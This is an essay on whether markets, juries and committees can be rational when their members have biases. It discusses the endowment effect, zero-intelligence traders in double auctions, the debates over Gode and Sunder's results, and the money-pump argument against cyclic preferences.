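# Whether Markets and Other Institutions Can Be Rational When Their Members Are Not

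## What it means for a person or an institution to be rational

Economists and psychologists have documented many systematic errors in how people judge and choose. For example, people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, and they misjudge odds in predictable ways. The same people trade in markets, sit on juries and vote on committees. Some of these institutions produce much more sensible results than their members' own judgement would lead you to expect, while others do worse. Researchers have argued for decades about how to reconcile these findings. They disagree about the evidence and about whether the word "rational", which normally describes people, can apply to an institution at all.

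*The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an experiment in which students in an advanced economics class at Cornell University first traded tokens. The experimenters told each student what a token was worth to him or her, a different sum for each, and gave tokens to half the class. The students wrote down the prices at which they would buy or sell, and the experimenters calculated the price at which purchases and sales balanced. In all three rounds, that price exactly matched the theoretical prediction.

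Then the experimenters gave a coffee mug to every second student and ran the same kind of market again. Because chance decided who got a mug, about half the mugs, or 11, should have been sold to students who valued them more. The four rounds produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, and the median buyer would not pay much more than $2.50.

The same students, under nearly the same rules, made a market in tokens that worked almost perfectly and another market that barely worked. The token result shows that the students understood the task and that the rules were sound. It does not show that a market stops people from overvaluing what they own, because a token is worth whatever the experimenter will pay for it, which leaves little room for attachment.

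### A rational person

Decision theorists, who study how a person ought to choose, judge whether someone's desires are consistent, not whether they are wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions. A person's preferences are complete if she can compare any two options, and transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Transitivity has more defenders, but many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness. A sensible person might have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty.

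The simplest way to violate this standard is to have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022) gives an example with coffee in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose you cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but you can taste the difference between one and three. You prefer less sugar when you can't taste the difference, and more when you can. You then prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Each preference sounds reasonable, but together they form a cycle. The usual objection to having such preferences is that they leave you open to a money pump, a series of trades, each of which you accept willingly, that returns you to your starting point with less money.

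The other half of the definition concerns chance. A rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and change by the right amount when she gets new evidence. She also weighs each possible result of a choice by how likely it is. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three-quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and her other choices among gambles on these trips must be consistent with that position. Economists say that such a person maximises expected utility.

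Nobody meets this standard all the time, but that need not matter much for a market or a vote. If a thousand people guess the number of coins in a jar and their mistakes scatter evenly on both sides, the average guess can be very accurate. A bias, however, is a systematic error of choice or judgement that leans the same way in most people, so the average of a thousand biased guesses is still biased. Three biases recur in the research on markets.

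The endowment effect is valuing a thing more because one owns it. Kahneman and his co-authors describe an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle, which later rose to $200 at auction. The economist now drinks a bottle occasionally, but would neither sell one nor buy another at $200. Refusing to sell suggests that the economist values a bottle at more than $200, while refusing to buy suggests a value below $200.

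Preference reversal is choosing one bet over another while putting a higher price on the bet not chosen. Suppose a parent at a school fair can have one of two raffle tickets, one with an 80% chance of a $10 voucher and the other with a 20% chance of a $45 voucher. She chooses the safer ticket. But when asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each ticket, she says $7 for the safer one and $9 for the riskier one. If she means those prices, her preferences form a cycle: she prefers the safer ticket to the riskier one, finds the riskier one as good as $9, prefers $9 to $7, and finds $7 as good as the safer ticket.

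Base-rate neglect is judging a probability from the latest signal and ignoring how common the event is. For example, you hear a car alarm in the night and conclude that someone is stealing a car. Suppose that on a given night thieves try to steal one car in a thousand and always set off the alarm, and that a cat or a passing lorry sets off the alarm in one in fifty of the others. A thousand cars then produce one true alarm and about twenty false ones, so the chance that you are hearing a theft is about 5%.

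### A small market

Vernon Smith, who built much of the experimental study of markets, uses "institution" in *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2002) to mean the market rules that determine which messages people may send and how those messages become contracts. Juries and voting systems are institutions in the same sense.

The double auction is the market institution that experimenters have studied most. Buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. Suppose four people each want to buy a lamp and four others each have one to sell. The buyers would pay at most $10, $8, $6 and $4, and the sellers would accept no less than $2, $4, $5 and $9. At $3, all four buyers want a lamp but only one seller is willing to sell. At $8, three sellers are willing but only two buyers are. At any price between $5 and $6, three people want to buy and three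 want to sell. Economists call a price in this range, with three lamps sold, a competitive equilibrium, because supply equals demand.

Three trades at such a price move lamps from sellers who together valued them at $11 to buyers who together value them at $24. The gain is $13, the largest possible. Allocative efficiency is the share of the largest possible gains from trade that is actually achieved, so here it is 100%.

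A market can easily do worse without anyone making a bad deal. Suppose the $4 buyer pays the $2 seller $3, the $6 buyer pays the $4 seller $5, the $8 buyer pays the $5 seller $6.50, and the $10 buyer pays the $9 seller $9.50. Everyone trades and is better off, but the total gain is $8, or 62% of what was available, because one lamp went to the buyer who valued it least and another came from the seller who was most reluctant to sell.

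Something like this happened in an early classroom experiment by the economist Edward Chamberlin. His students walked about the room haggling in pairs, and they made too many trades, at widely scattered prices, according to EconPort's *Double Auction Market*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics. Smith, who had seen the exercise as a graduate student at Harvard, kept the buyers and sellers but changed the rules so that everyone could see every bid and ask. In the lamp market, this helps because the $2 seller has no reason to take $3 while somebody is openly bidding $5.50, and the $10 buyer has no reason to pay $9.50 while somebody is openly asking $5.50. Smith's markets settled quickly near the competitive price, with as few as three or four sellers, and no trader needed to know what the good was worth to anybody else.

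That last point interested Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist whose work Smith draws on. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that the economic problem of a society is how to use knowledge that no single mind has. For example, when a new use for tin appears or a mine closes, the price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin or look for substitutes, though hardly any of them know what happened. They need to know only that tin has become harder to get compared with other things, and they can learn that from the price. In the lamp market, the $9 seller can learn from a price of $5.50 that other people will sell their lamps for less, and the $4 buyer can learn that other people will pay more for one.

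It is harder to say what a good is "worth" in the mug market than in the token market. The experimenters had fixed everyone's values for the tokens, so they could calculate the efficient result in advance. For the mugs, they inferred that half should change hands by assuming that owners like mugs, on average, as much as non-owners do. If giving up a mug really is as bad for its owner as losing $5.25, the few trades that took place may have been all the trades worth making, and the market was efficient. Kahneman and colleagues report evidence that ownership adds more to the pain of giving a thing up than to its appeal. So whether the mug market failed depends partly on whether one counts that pain as a real loss or as a mistake.

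### Three meanings of "a rational institution"

When people call a market or a court rational, they may mean that it allocates goods efficiently, in the sense just given. They may mean that its prices or verdicts are accurate, as when the odds on a horse match its real chance of winning or a jury convicts the guilty. Or they may mean that its choices are consistent, as a rational person's are, so that it does not pick A over B, B over C and then C over A. An institution can easily have one of these properties without the others.

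Suppose traders buy and sell tickets that pay $100 if a certain horse wins. The horse's real chance is 2%, but every trader estimates it at between 8% and 12%. The traders with the highest estimates end up with the tickets, at a price of around $10 to $12, and nobody wants to trade further. The market has allocated the tickets perfectly by the traders' own estimates, but as a forecast its price is too high by a factor of five or more.

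A court can be accurate but wasteful, as when it correctly establishes that one neighbour owes another $5,000 after the two have spent $20,000 on lawyers. A housing office that hands out flats in alphabetical order of surname is consistent, because its ranking of applicants is complete and transitive, but it ignores who needs a flat or who would value it most.

A group's preferences can also be inconsistent when each member's are consistent. If a third of a committee ranks three plans A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern known as a Condorcet cycle. The committee as a single chooser is then irrational by the decision theorist's standard, although every member meets it.

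### Four views

The first view is that an institution's rationality comes from its rules, whatever its members are like. Smith, the view's leading proponent, calls rules and practices ecologically rational when they fit their setting well, and he thinks they can do so even if no one designed or understands them. *The Supply and Demand Model Predicts Behavior in Thousands of Experiments* (2020), a Marginal Revolution blog post on classroom double auctions, says that "the market is intelligent even when the traders are not." In the extreme version, the traders could be zero-intelligence programs that post bids and asks at random.

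On the second view, markets correct their members. Errors cost people money, so they notice them and, after enough rounds, stop making them. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, call this mechanism market discipline. They cite the experimental economist Charles Plott for the optimistic form of the view, in which the biases psychologists study hardly matter once a market has repeated often enough.

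The third view is that markets pass errors on or enlarge them. The economist Richard Thaler, one of the three researchers who ran the mug markets, is its best-known defender. The mug traders had four rounds to learn, but the number of trades showed no upward trend.

The fourth view is that a group cannot be rational or irrational. The economist James Buchanan argued this in the 1950s, against colleagues who worried that majority voting was irrational because it could cycle, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. In decision theory, an agent is usually something that can deliberate and act, normally an individual person. On this view, a market has no beliefs or wants, so it cannot have incoherent ones. The objection applies most strongly to consistency as a standard of rationality. Someone who accepts it can still say that a market allocates lamps well, if "well" means well for the people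 who end up with the lamps.

The first three views make different factual claims, and experimenters can test some of them by holding the rules fixed and changing the traders. If the rules produce the result, replacing experts with novices should make little difference. If markets correct people's errors, experienced traders should show less of the endowment effect or fewer preference reversals than beginners, ideally even in a market that is new to them. If markets pass errors on, the biases should persist despite experience and affect prices.

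Loomes and colleagues insist on distinguishing biases in individuals from biases in prices, and the lamp market shows why. Suppose the $10 buyer mistakenly becomes willing to pay $15. There are still three trades at between $5 and $6. But if the $6 buyer wrongly decides that a lamp is worth only $4.50, the price falls to between $4.50 and $5 and a worthwhile trade disappears. That buyer is a marginal trader, one whose bids lie near the market price and so help to set it. A market full of biased people can therefore have an unbiased price if its marginal traders judge value correctly, but a single marginal trader's error can bias the price. Whether marginal traders usually judge correctly is an empirical question, and so is whether traders who err lose enough money over time to stop affecting the price.

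Smith concludes from laboratory experiments that markets for goods people buy and use up do about as well as rational choice theory predicts, but that asset markets do worse. Buying shares leaves much more room for error because the buyer has to judge what they will pay in the future and what other people will give for them in the meantime, whereas a buyer of lamps has to know only what a lamp is worth to her.

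## The view that the rules do the work

In his 1945 essay against central planning, Hayek had in mind people like a lamp buyer who knows only what a lamp is worth to her. He thought planners misunderstood which knowledge matters. Much of it is ordinary and short-lived, such as the fact that a ship is about to leave half empty, a house has just come up for rent, or a machine is standing idle. Shippers and estate agents make their living from such facts, and no planner could gather them before they went out of date.

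Hayek's people are ignorant but rational. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin go up sensibly uses less of it. So Hayek's argument doesn't by itself show that a market can work well when people misjudge what they want or respond foolishly to prices. The view that rules can make an institution rational whatever its members are like needs a stronger argument.

Smith partly agrees with this view. He distinguishes ecological rationality from what he calls constructivist rationality, in which somebody deliberately works out the best rule or choice and then adopts it. In one of his examples, economists used constructivist reasoning to argue that American airlines should be allowed to choose their own routes and fares. Once the government agreed, the airlines rebuilt their networks around a few hub airports, which the reformers had not predicted. The hubs suited the new setting, although nobody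 had designed the system as a whole.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer also uses the phrase "ecological rationality", but Erwin Dekker and Blaž Remic, who study the history and method of economics, distinguish his use from Smith's. Gigerenzer asks whether a person's rule of thumb suits that person's surroundings. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, without calculating where the ball will land. Smith asks whether a set of market rules suits the people who trade under it. Gigerenzer thinks individuals are less foolish than psychologists' tests suggest, but Smith's markets could work well even if Gigerenzer were wrong about that.

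The economist Shyam Sunder states the strongest version of the view in *The importance of structural rationality*. He compares a market to a feather. Many of a bird's bright colours come from the way tiny fibres scatter light, not from pigment, so if you crush the feather between your fingers it turns a dull brown. Sunder thinks a market's efficiency likewise depends on how the market arranges its traders, and that you won't find it by examining them one at a time.

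### Random shoppers

The American economist Gary Becker made an early argument of this kind in 1962, concluding that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational" (quoted in Tubaro 2009, *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*). His claim is easy to check with numbers.

Suppose every household has $100 to spend on two goods, x and y, which both cost $1. The households don't know what they want, so each picks a point at random on its budget line, which runs from 100 units of x and no y to 100 units of y and no x. On average they buy 50 units of x. If the price of x doubles to $2, nobody can buy more than 50 units, and the average purchase falls to 25.

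Part of that fall comes from the households being poorer. Raising everyone's income to $150 removes this effect, because that is just enough to buy the old average basket at the new prices (50 units of x for $100 and 50 of y for $50). The most anyone can buy is now 75 units of x, and the average is 37.5, still below 50. So people buy less of a good when its price rises, as in textbook theory, because the higher price takes away some of their options, even though no household in the example paid any attention to the price.

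This is true of the crowd but not of every household. When the price doubles and income stays at $100, one household in four buys more x than before by chance. Across thousands of households, these chance differences cancel out.

The argument shows little more than the direction in which purchases respond to price. Households that choose at random spend, on average, half their money on x at any price, so the example predicts the same response for salt as for foreign holidays. It also gives no reason to think that anyone is well served, since a household allergic to x would still spend, on average, half its income on it.

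The argument also depends on the errors being random. Suppose the households share a bias and take a high price as a sign of quality. They spend $30 on x when it costs $1 and $80 when it costs $2. They buy 30 units at the low price and 40 at the high one, so demand rises with price even though their budgets still limit what they can buy.

### Random traders

Many people blamed the 1987 American stock market crash on computer programs that traded automatically. Sunder was sceptical, and he set up a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University, partly to learn how such programs behave in a double auction.

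His students, most of them studying for an MBA, first traded by hand, with six buyers and six sellers. Each seller had a private list of costs, such as $34 for the first unit sold and $46 for the second. Each buyer had a private list of values. Supply and demand crossed at a price between $82 and $86, though no trader knew this, and prices soon settled in the low eighties.

Next the students wrote programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common with one another or with how the students had traded by hand. Prices began near $100, the middle of the permitted range, and soon fell to the same $82 to $86, but they continued to fluctuate more than they had in the students' own trading.

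The students then wanted their teacher to enter a program too. Sunder and his colleague Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line program. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory and learned nothing. When twelve copies of it traded with one another, prices varied more than in either earlier market but still moved close to the competitive price. More surprisingly, the copies obtained around 99% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as the students had. Gode and Sunder were sure their software was faulty and spent months looking for the mistake. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

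Gode and Sunder (1993) reported a fuller set of experiments in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, and Niu and Parsons (2018) describe the design in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*. Gode and Sunder tested five sets of costs and values, each with three kinds of trader: people, random programs that could not trade at a loss, and random programs that could bid or ask anything. The unconstrained programs produced prices with no pattern and missed much of the possible gains from trade. The constrained programs came close to 100% efficiency. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, and that the invisible hand can generate "aggregate rationality not only from individual rationality but also from individual irrationality".

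### Working through a small case

Suppose three people want a kettle and would pay at most $10, $8 and $4. Three others each have one to sell and would accept no less than $2, $5 and $9. The best outcome is for the $10 and $8 buyers to get the kettles of the $2 and $5 sellers, at a price between $5 and $8. The gain is $18 minus $7, or $11, no matter which buyer gets which kettle.

The total gain falls when a buyer or seller who should not trade at all takes the place of one who should, which Sunder calls displacement. If the $4 buyer pays the $2 seller $3, they gain $2 between them, but the $5 seller can then supply only one of the other two buyers. If she sells to the $10 buyer, the $8 buyer goes without and the total gain is $7. If she sells to the $8 buyer, the $10 buyer can still deal with the $9 seller, and the total is $6.

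If the six people are replaced with random programs that will accept any price, all three kettles eventually change hands. The buyers' values add up to $22 and the sellers' to $16, so the total gain is $6 whoever trades with whom, which is 55% of the maximum.

The result improves if the programs refuse to trade at a loss but meet in pairs, much as Chamberlin's students did. If every pair that could gain is equally likely to trade next, and trading continues until no such pair is left, the average gain is about $8.20, or 75%.

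Finally, suppose the same loss-avoiding programs trade in an auction. In each round, each buyer bids a random amount between zero and its value, and each seller asks a random amount between its cost and $12. If the highest bid is at least as high as the lowest ask, those two trade and leave. If not, all the traders draw new prices. The average gain is now about $10.80, or 98% of the possible $11, and about 95 runs in 100 reach the full amount.

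The auction does better because a buyer with a higher value tends to bid higher, even if it bids at random. In the first round, the $4 buyer has only a one in fifteen chance of making the highest of the three bids, compared with a one in three chance of winning a lottery. Even when it bids highest, it gets a kettle only if the $2 seller has asked for less than the bid. The $4 buyer therefore makes the first trade in only about 1.4% of runs.

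The same process narrows the range of prices. At the start, the price can be anywhere from $2 to $10. The most common first trade is between the $10 buyer and the $2 seller, and once those two have left, the only pair that can still gain is the $8 buyer and the $5 seller. Their price has to lie between $5 and $8, which is the competitive range. Niu and Parsons report that Gode and Sunder explain the drift of prices in their own markets this way.

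In the kettle market, the auction rules add 23 percentage points if the traders refuse to trade at a loss, and nothing otherwise. So one can't simply divide the credit between the rules and the traders. Much of the argument over Gode and Sunder's result has been about where this refusal comes from.

### What each rule adds

Gode and Sunder later added the rules of the auction one at a time to see how much each contributes. They begin with one buyer, who values a good at $1, and one seller, whose cost is zero. Both pick prices at random between zero and $1. Half the time the bid is below the ask and they don't trade, so the expected efficiency is 50% if they have only one chance. It rises to 75% with two rounds and 97% with five. Letting traders try again is a rule, though it is so ordinary that it is easy to overlook, and Sunder thinks it may explain why double auctions outperform sealed-bid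 auctions, which allow only one round.

Next, suppose the good is certain to sell, but many rival buyers also want it and value it at a lower amount, b. If the seller hands the good out by lottery, a rival almost certainly gets it, and if b is near zero, almost the whole gain is lost.

Suppose instead that the highest bidder wins and must pay. In a large crowd, one of the rivals will bid almost b, the value they place on the good. The $1 buyer, who bids at random, beats that bid with probability 1 − b and loses to it with probability b. If a rival wins, the loss is 1 − b, so the expected loss is b(1 − b), which is at most 25 cents, when b is 50 cents. Two rules, that the highest bid wins and that bidders must honour their bids, are therefore enough to guarantee an expected efficiency of at least 75%, even if the traders don't think about what they are doing. The loss is limited because rivals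 who value the good at very little rarely outbid the $1 buyer, and those who often outbid him value it nearly as much as he does.

Sunder reports that the worst case improves to 81% when sellers can also post asks, because a rival then succeeds only if he bids more than both the right buyer's bid and the seller's ask. Collecting a batch of bids before choosing the highest also helps, because the right buyer does no better than in a lottery if the seller accepts the first bid that arrives. But a market that waits to collect bids takes longer to find a price, and Sunder thinks this is why some exchanges prefer to match orders continuously.

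The rule that lets traders redraw prices matters more than it seems to. Gode and Sunder's programs draw new prices again and again, so a pair that ought to trade gets many chances to do so. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* examines what happens when traders can't redraw. Avoiding losses is then not enough for an efficient result. The continuous double auction still does better than the other sequential procedures in the study, which supports the view that rules matter. But learning, which slightly reduces efficiency when traders can redraw, raises it sharply when they can't. So the less often traders can retry, the more it matters that they choose sensible prices to begin with, and a real trader with limited time won't draw hundreds of random prices.

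Somebody also has to make the rules. Gode and Sunder described them in 1997 as a residue of human thinking, refined over a long time, and wrote that "if the trading rules are 'smart', the traders need not be". Tubaro objects that a market still depends on people after it is built. An auction's members have to keep consenting to the rules and honouring their bids, so the auction relies on their present good sense as well as on past thinking.

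### Whose restraint is it?

Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as part of the market. If a trader can't pay, the deal can't go through, so any market has to stop people from spending money they don't have. They called this market discipline and concluded that the traders needed no intelligence.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that this confuses what a buyer has with what a good is worth to him. Suppose that the man who values a kettle at $4 has $50 in his pocket. The organisers have a good reason to stop him from bidding $60. They have no reason to stop him from bidding $20, and no practical way to do it, since they would have to find out how much he values the kettle and take $46 from him. He doesn't bid $20 because he doesn't want to pay that much for something he values at $4.

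Gjerstad and Shachat call this individual rationality, meaning that traders take part only in trades that leave them no worse off. Random traders reach efficient outcomes if they have it but not otherwise, so Gjerstad and Shachat attribute the efficiency to the traders' behaviour. They add that the result was not entirely new. In 1975 the economists Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter proved that if people propose trades at random, but never one that would make them worse off, then under weak conditions they eventually reach a point at which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A double auction is a special case of this process.

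Tubaro agrees that the ban on losses is a feature of the traders, but she thinks it requires very little of them, because a person can avoid bad deals without looking for the best one. She finds the same weak requirement in the work of Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about the value of bridges and water supplies in the 1840s. Dupuit's consumers never pay more for a thing than they think it is worth, but they don't try to maximize their gains.

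She also points out that the experiments built in a second kind of sensible behaviour. Buyers of several units had to buy the one they valued most first, and sellers had to sell their cheapest first. In Dupuit's example, a household would pay up to 50 francs a unit for its first water, which it needs for personal use, then less for scrubbing the floors, and one franc a unit for running a fountain. A household that filled the fountain first and went thirsty would be irrational, and Gode and Sunder's set-up ruled out that kind of behaviour.

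This objection is weaker than the one about losses, because Gode and Sunder reported similar results when each trader had only one unit. But Tubaro describes a later experiment by Paul Brewer and three colleagues that is harder to answer. They replaced every unit as soon as somebody traded it, so that supply and demand stayed the same. Prices in the kettle market narrowed because the keenest traders left, but in Brewer's markets somebody equally keen always took their place. The random programs' prices then showed no tendency to move towards equilibrium.

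Sunder has answered that the ban on losses is so weak that it is hard to distinguish from the limits a market already puts on its members. But in the same chapter he writes that he and Gode assume that traders can refuse offers and have the judgement to avoid losses. Judgement belongs to a trader, so this seems to me to concede the critics' main point. His remaining claim is still substantial, because being able to turn down a bad deal is far less than decision theorists require of a rational person, and few economists before 1993 would have expected so little to be enough.

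How much this helps depends on whether real people can tell a bad deal from a good one. In a laboratory, the experimenter gives each trader a value written on a card, but the biases in the previous section concern people who aren't given one. The parent at the school fair, who chooses one raffle ticket but puts a higher price on the other, has no single value for either, so it isn't clear what would count as a loss for her.

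Suppose an advertisement convinces the $4 buyer in the kettle market that a kettle is worth $9 to him. He bids deliberately and would never knowingly pay too much. The auction will give kettles to him and to the $10 buyer, at a price between $8 and $9. This result is perfect by the values the traders act on, but measured by what the kettles are really worth to them, the gain is $7 out of a possible $11. The rules protect people well from erratic bidding, but not from misjudging what a good is worth to them.

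Sunder does have some evidence about errors of judgement. He and Karim Jamal filled double auctions for a risky asset with programs, some of which estimated its value by the laws of probability and others by rules of thumb that psychologists know to be biased. Prices converged to the same equilibrium with either kind of program. So a market can reach the same prices despite some kinds of mistaken belief, but because Jamal and Sunder wrote the programs, the experiment doesn't show how often people's own mistakes are harmless.

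### Efficient markets with the wrong prices

Gode and Sunder also claimed that their random traders' prices converged to the competitive price. Gjerstad and Shachat deny this. They compared 150 simulated periods with periods from five sessions in which people traded. The standard deviation of prices, which measures how widely they scatter, was typically 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for the people.

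They ask the reader to imagine a grain exchange on which the first wheat contract of the day sells for $624, the next for $371 and the third for $736, until the last sells for $514, which happens to be close to the competitive price. The next day it all happens again. Nobody would say that such a market had found its price. Gode and Sunder can fairly reply that the range of prices narrows within each day. But the programs, unlike people, carry nothing over to the next day.

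Most of the gap disappears when traders learn a little. In a model that Gjerstad developed from earlier work with John Dickhaut, a seller looks at which recent asks buyers accepted, estimates the chance that each possible ask will be accepted, and picks the one with the best expected profit. Buyers choose their bids the same way. The scatter of prices in that model is 1.74, almost exactly what people produce.

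Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price among random traders can be well away from the competitive price when supply and demand have different shapes, and that the size of the error is predictable. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, a set of lecture slides, explains why. A trade can happen only where the range of random bids overlaps the range of random asks. Errors above and below the competitive price cancel if that overlap is symmetrical around the price, but not otherwise.

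For example, suppose that ten sellers each have a good that cost them $50, and that five buyers would each pay up to $100. Only five sellers can make a sale, so they would undercut one another until the price reached the competitive level of $50. But random sellers never ask for less than $50 and often ask for more, so the average price has to be above $50. If just one of these buyers and one of these sellers draw random prices, up to $200 for the seller, until a bid meets an ask, the price averages about $67 if the ask sets it and about $83 if the bid does.

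This market is still perfectly efficient, since each of the five buyers ends up with a good worth $50 more to him than it was to the seller. Random traders here put goods in the right hands, but they do badly at producing a price that accurately reflects scarcity, the kind of price Hayek wanted from a market.

Human traders can also miss the competitive price. Niu and Parsons describe an early experiment of Smith's in which all the sellers had the same cost, and the traders settled at a fairly stable price above the competitive one. But Cliff found that a small addition to the random program was enough to produce prices that behave like those of human traders, even in the lopsided markets. Each of his traders has a target profit margin, which it raises after a deal at a better price than its own and lowers when it is being undercut or outbid.

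### Cleverer traders

The rules of an auction don't fully determine its results. Researchers have many times put better traders in the same auction, and this made a large difference, though mostly not to the total gains from trade.

In 2001 a team at IBM put people and learning programs into the same double auctions. Cliff reports each kind of trader's profit as a share of what it would have been at the competitive price. Cliff's programs averaged 1.030, IBM's 1.023, and the people 0.876. A market as a whole can't score more than 1, so the programs must have taken some of their profit from the people. Intelligence affected how the gains were divided, which gives a trader good reason to want more of it even in a market that is efficient without it.

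A clever trading strategy can also make the market worse. In 1990 the Santa Fe Institute held a tournament for trading programs, and a simple one by the economist Todd Kaplan won. It waits until the best bid and the best ask are close together, or until time is running out, and then takes the deal. It beat programs that made statistical forecasts or learned from experience, but it relies on other traders to post prices. According to *Time Matters* (Hanifan, Watson and colleagues, 2021), the market becomes less efficient when too many traders use this strategy. Gode and Sunder's programs post prices constantly, without regard to their own advantage, which may partly explain why their markets are efficient.

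Even the ranking of the clever programs depends on whether a simulation accounts for the time they take to calculate. Hanifan and colleagues simulated a market in which programs that take longer to calculate also take longer to act. In that market, a program that just improves on the best current price by the smallest possible step did better than a far more complex one that had beaten people and other programs in earlier studies.

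Ishbulatov (2026), in *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo*, proposes filling a simulated double auction with neural networks, each trained to imitate a different sort of real trader. Ishbulatov regards Gode and Sunder's result as an unanswered objection, since such traders may seem unnecessary if random programs already make the auction efficient. The paper's reply is that efficiency and realism are different targets. Random traders don't reproduce the typical patterns of real financial prices, in which extreme movements are far more common than a bell curve would suggest and turbulent days come in clusters. Ishbulatov has not yet built the simulation, so we don't know whether the neural networks would reproduce those patterns. Still, the distinction seems sound and fits the experiments above, in which the double auction helps most in securing the total gains from trade and has much less influence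 on the path of prices or the division of the gains.

### Compared with what?

No institution does well with every possible kind of member, so it is fairer to ask, as the economist Michael Mandler has, whether markets tolerate irrational people better than other mechanisms do. There are reasons to expect that they often will.

Suppose a thousand households are deciding whether to build a footbridge for $60,000, sharing the cost equally. Each writes down what the bridge is worth to it, and they build it if the total is at least $60,000. The bridge is worth $40 to each household, or $40,000 altogether, so they should not build it. But one household mistakenly writes $40,000 instead of $40. The total comes to $79,960, so they build the bridge. Every household pays $60 for something worth $40, and the group loses $20,000.

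If a kettle buyer makes the same slip and bids $40,000, very little happens. In most double auctions, a bid above the lowest ask trades at that ask, so she pays perhaps $7. At worst she gets a kettle that somebody else wanted more. Other people don't have to guess whether she is rational, because they need only look at the price. In the footbridge scheme, a household that suspected its neighbours of making mistakes might well misreport its own value to make up for them.

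Other arrangements can be robust too. A majority vote on the footbridge would also have withstood the mistake, since one confused household has only one vote. And a market is robust only if it is large compared with the mistake. Suppose the kettle market has a thousand traders of each type, making three thousand buyers and three thousand sellers, and the largest possible gain is $11,000. If one of the $4 buyers wrongly believes that a kettle is worth $9 to him, he displaces an $8 buyer, and the total gain falls by $4. If all thousand $4 buyers saw the same advertisement and made the same mistake, the loss would be $4,000, or 36% of the largest possible gain, the same share as in the market with six traders.

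The comparison also assumes that what a kettle is worth to one person doesn't depend on what other people think. What a share is worth does depend on that, and the double auction that works well for kettles can produce a price bubble when people trade shares in the laboratory.

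## The money-pump argument against intransitive preferences

A random program in a double auction does well as long as it refuses bad deals, but a person whose preferences form a cycle can lose money even if he refuses every deal that looks bad to him. He can make a series of trades, liking each one, and end up with what he started with, but poorer. Philosophers use this money pump as the standard argument that cyclic preferences are irrational. A market might discipline people with such preferences in this way, since they lose money each time they go around the cycle.

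### Three jobs

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, describe a Mr. S., whose department head offers him a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. would rather be a full professor than an associate, and an associate than an assistant, because in each case he cares more about the better title than about the extra $500. But he would rather be an assistant than a full professor, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the title.

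Davidson and his co-authors argue that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. They then add a scene credited to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. For $25, the department head lets Mr. S. move up from assistant to associate professor, and for another $25 from associate to full professor. As Mr. S. walks away satisfied, the department head remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, and offers to arrange that too. Ward Edwards and two colleagues introduced the name "money pump" ten years later.

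For example, suppose each job lasts a year and Mr. S. values one step up in rank at $600 but two steps together at only $900. He then prefers full professor to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full professor, each by $100.

Suppose Mr. S. starts as a full professor and the department head charges him $1 for each move he wants. He pays $1 to become an assistant professor, $1 to become an associate professor and $1 to become a full professor again. He now has the job he started with and $3 less, and he is willing to repeat the cycle. The department head could charge almost $100 a move, or nearly $300 a cycle. Mr. S. loses money because he will pay up to $600 for each of two steps of rank separately, but will sell both together for as little as $900.

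### What the argument needs

Gustafsson sets out the assumptions that turn this story into an argument about rationality. One is that Mr. S. would still prefer one job to another if he had to make a small payment to get it. He prefers the job by some margin, so he would pay some sum for it. If even the smallest coin is worth more to him than that margin, the exploiter can instead ask him to accept a small chance of losing a coin. The payment needn't be in money, but it has to be in something he cares about, because it isn't irrational to give away money you don't want.

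Another assumption is that Mr. S. acts on his preferences and that at each point he compares only the things he can still get, ignoring what he could have had earlier. Gustafsson calls this last condition decision-tree separability, and much of the dispute is about whether a rational person has to choose this way.

The remaining assumptions connect losing money with being irrational. One is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. The other is that preferences are irrational if they would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, even if that situation never comes up.

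Some preferences only appear cyclic. Gustafsson discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which someone prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to going mountaineering. But if the only alternative to mountaineering is staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. Staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home with a clear conscience, and once we separate the two, his preferences are transitive.

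If people could draw any distinction they liked between outcomes, however, nobody would ever be inconsistent. Mr. S. could say that a full professorship on Tuesday differs from one on Monday. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever a rational person has to be indifferent between them.

Another objection is that people change their minds. Davidson and colleagues reply that if someone's valuation of a thing changes over time, we can count the thing before and after the change as two alternatives, which removes the inconsistency. Other critics have said that Mr. S. could revise his preferences once he saw that he was losing money. He could, but having to give up his preferences to stop the losses does little to defend them.

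### Seeing it coming

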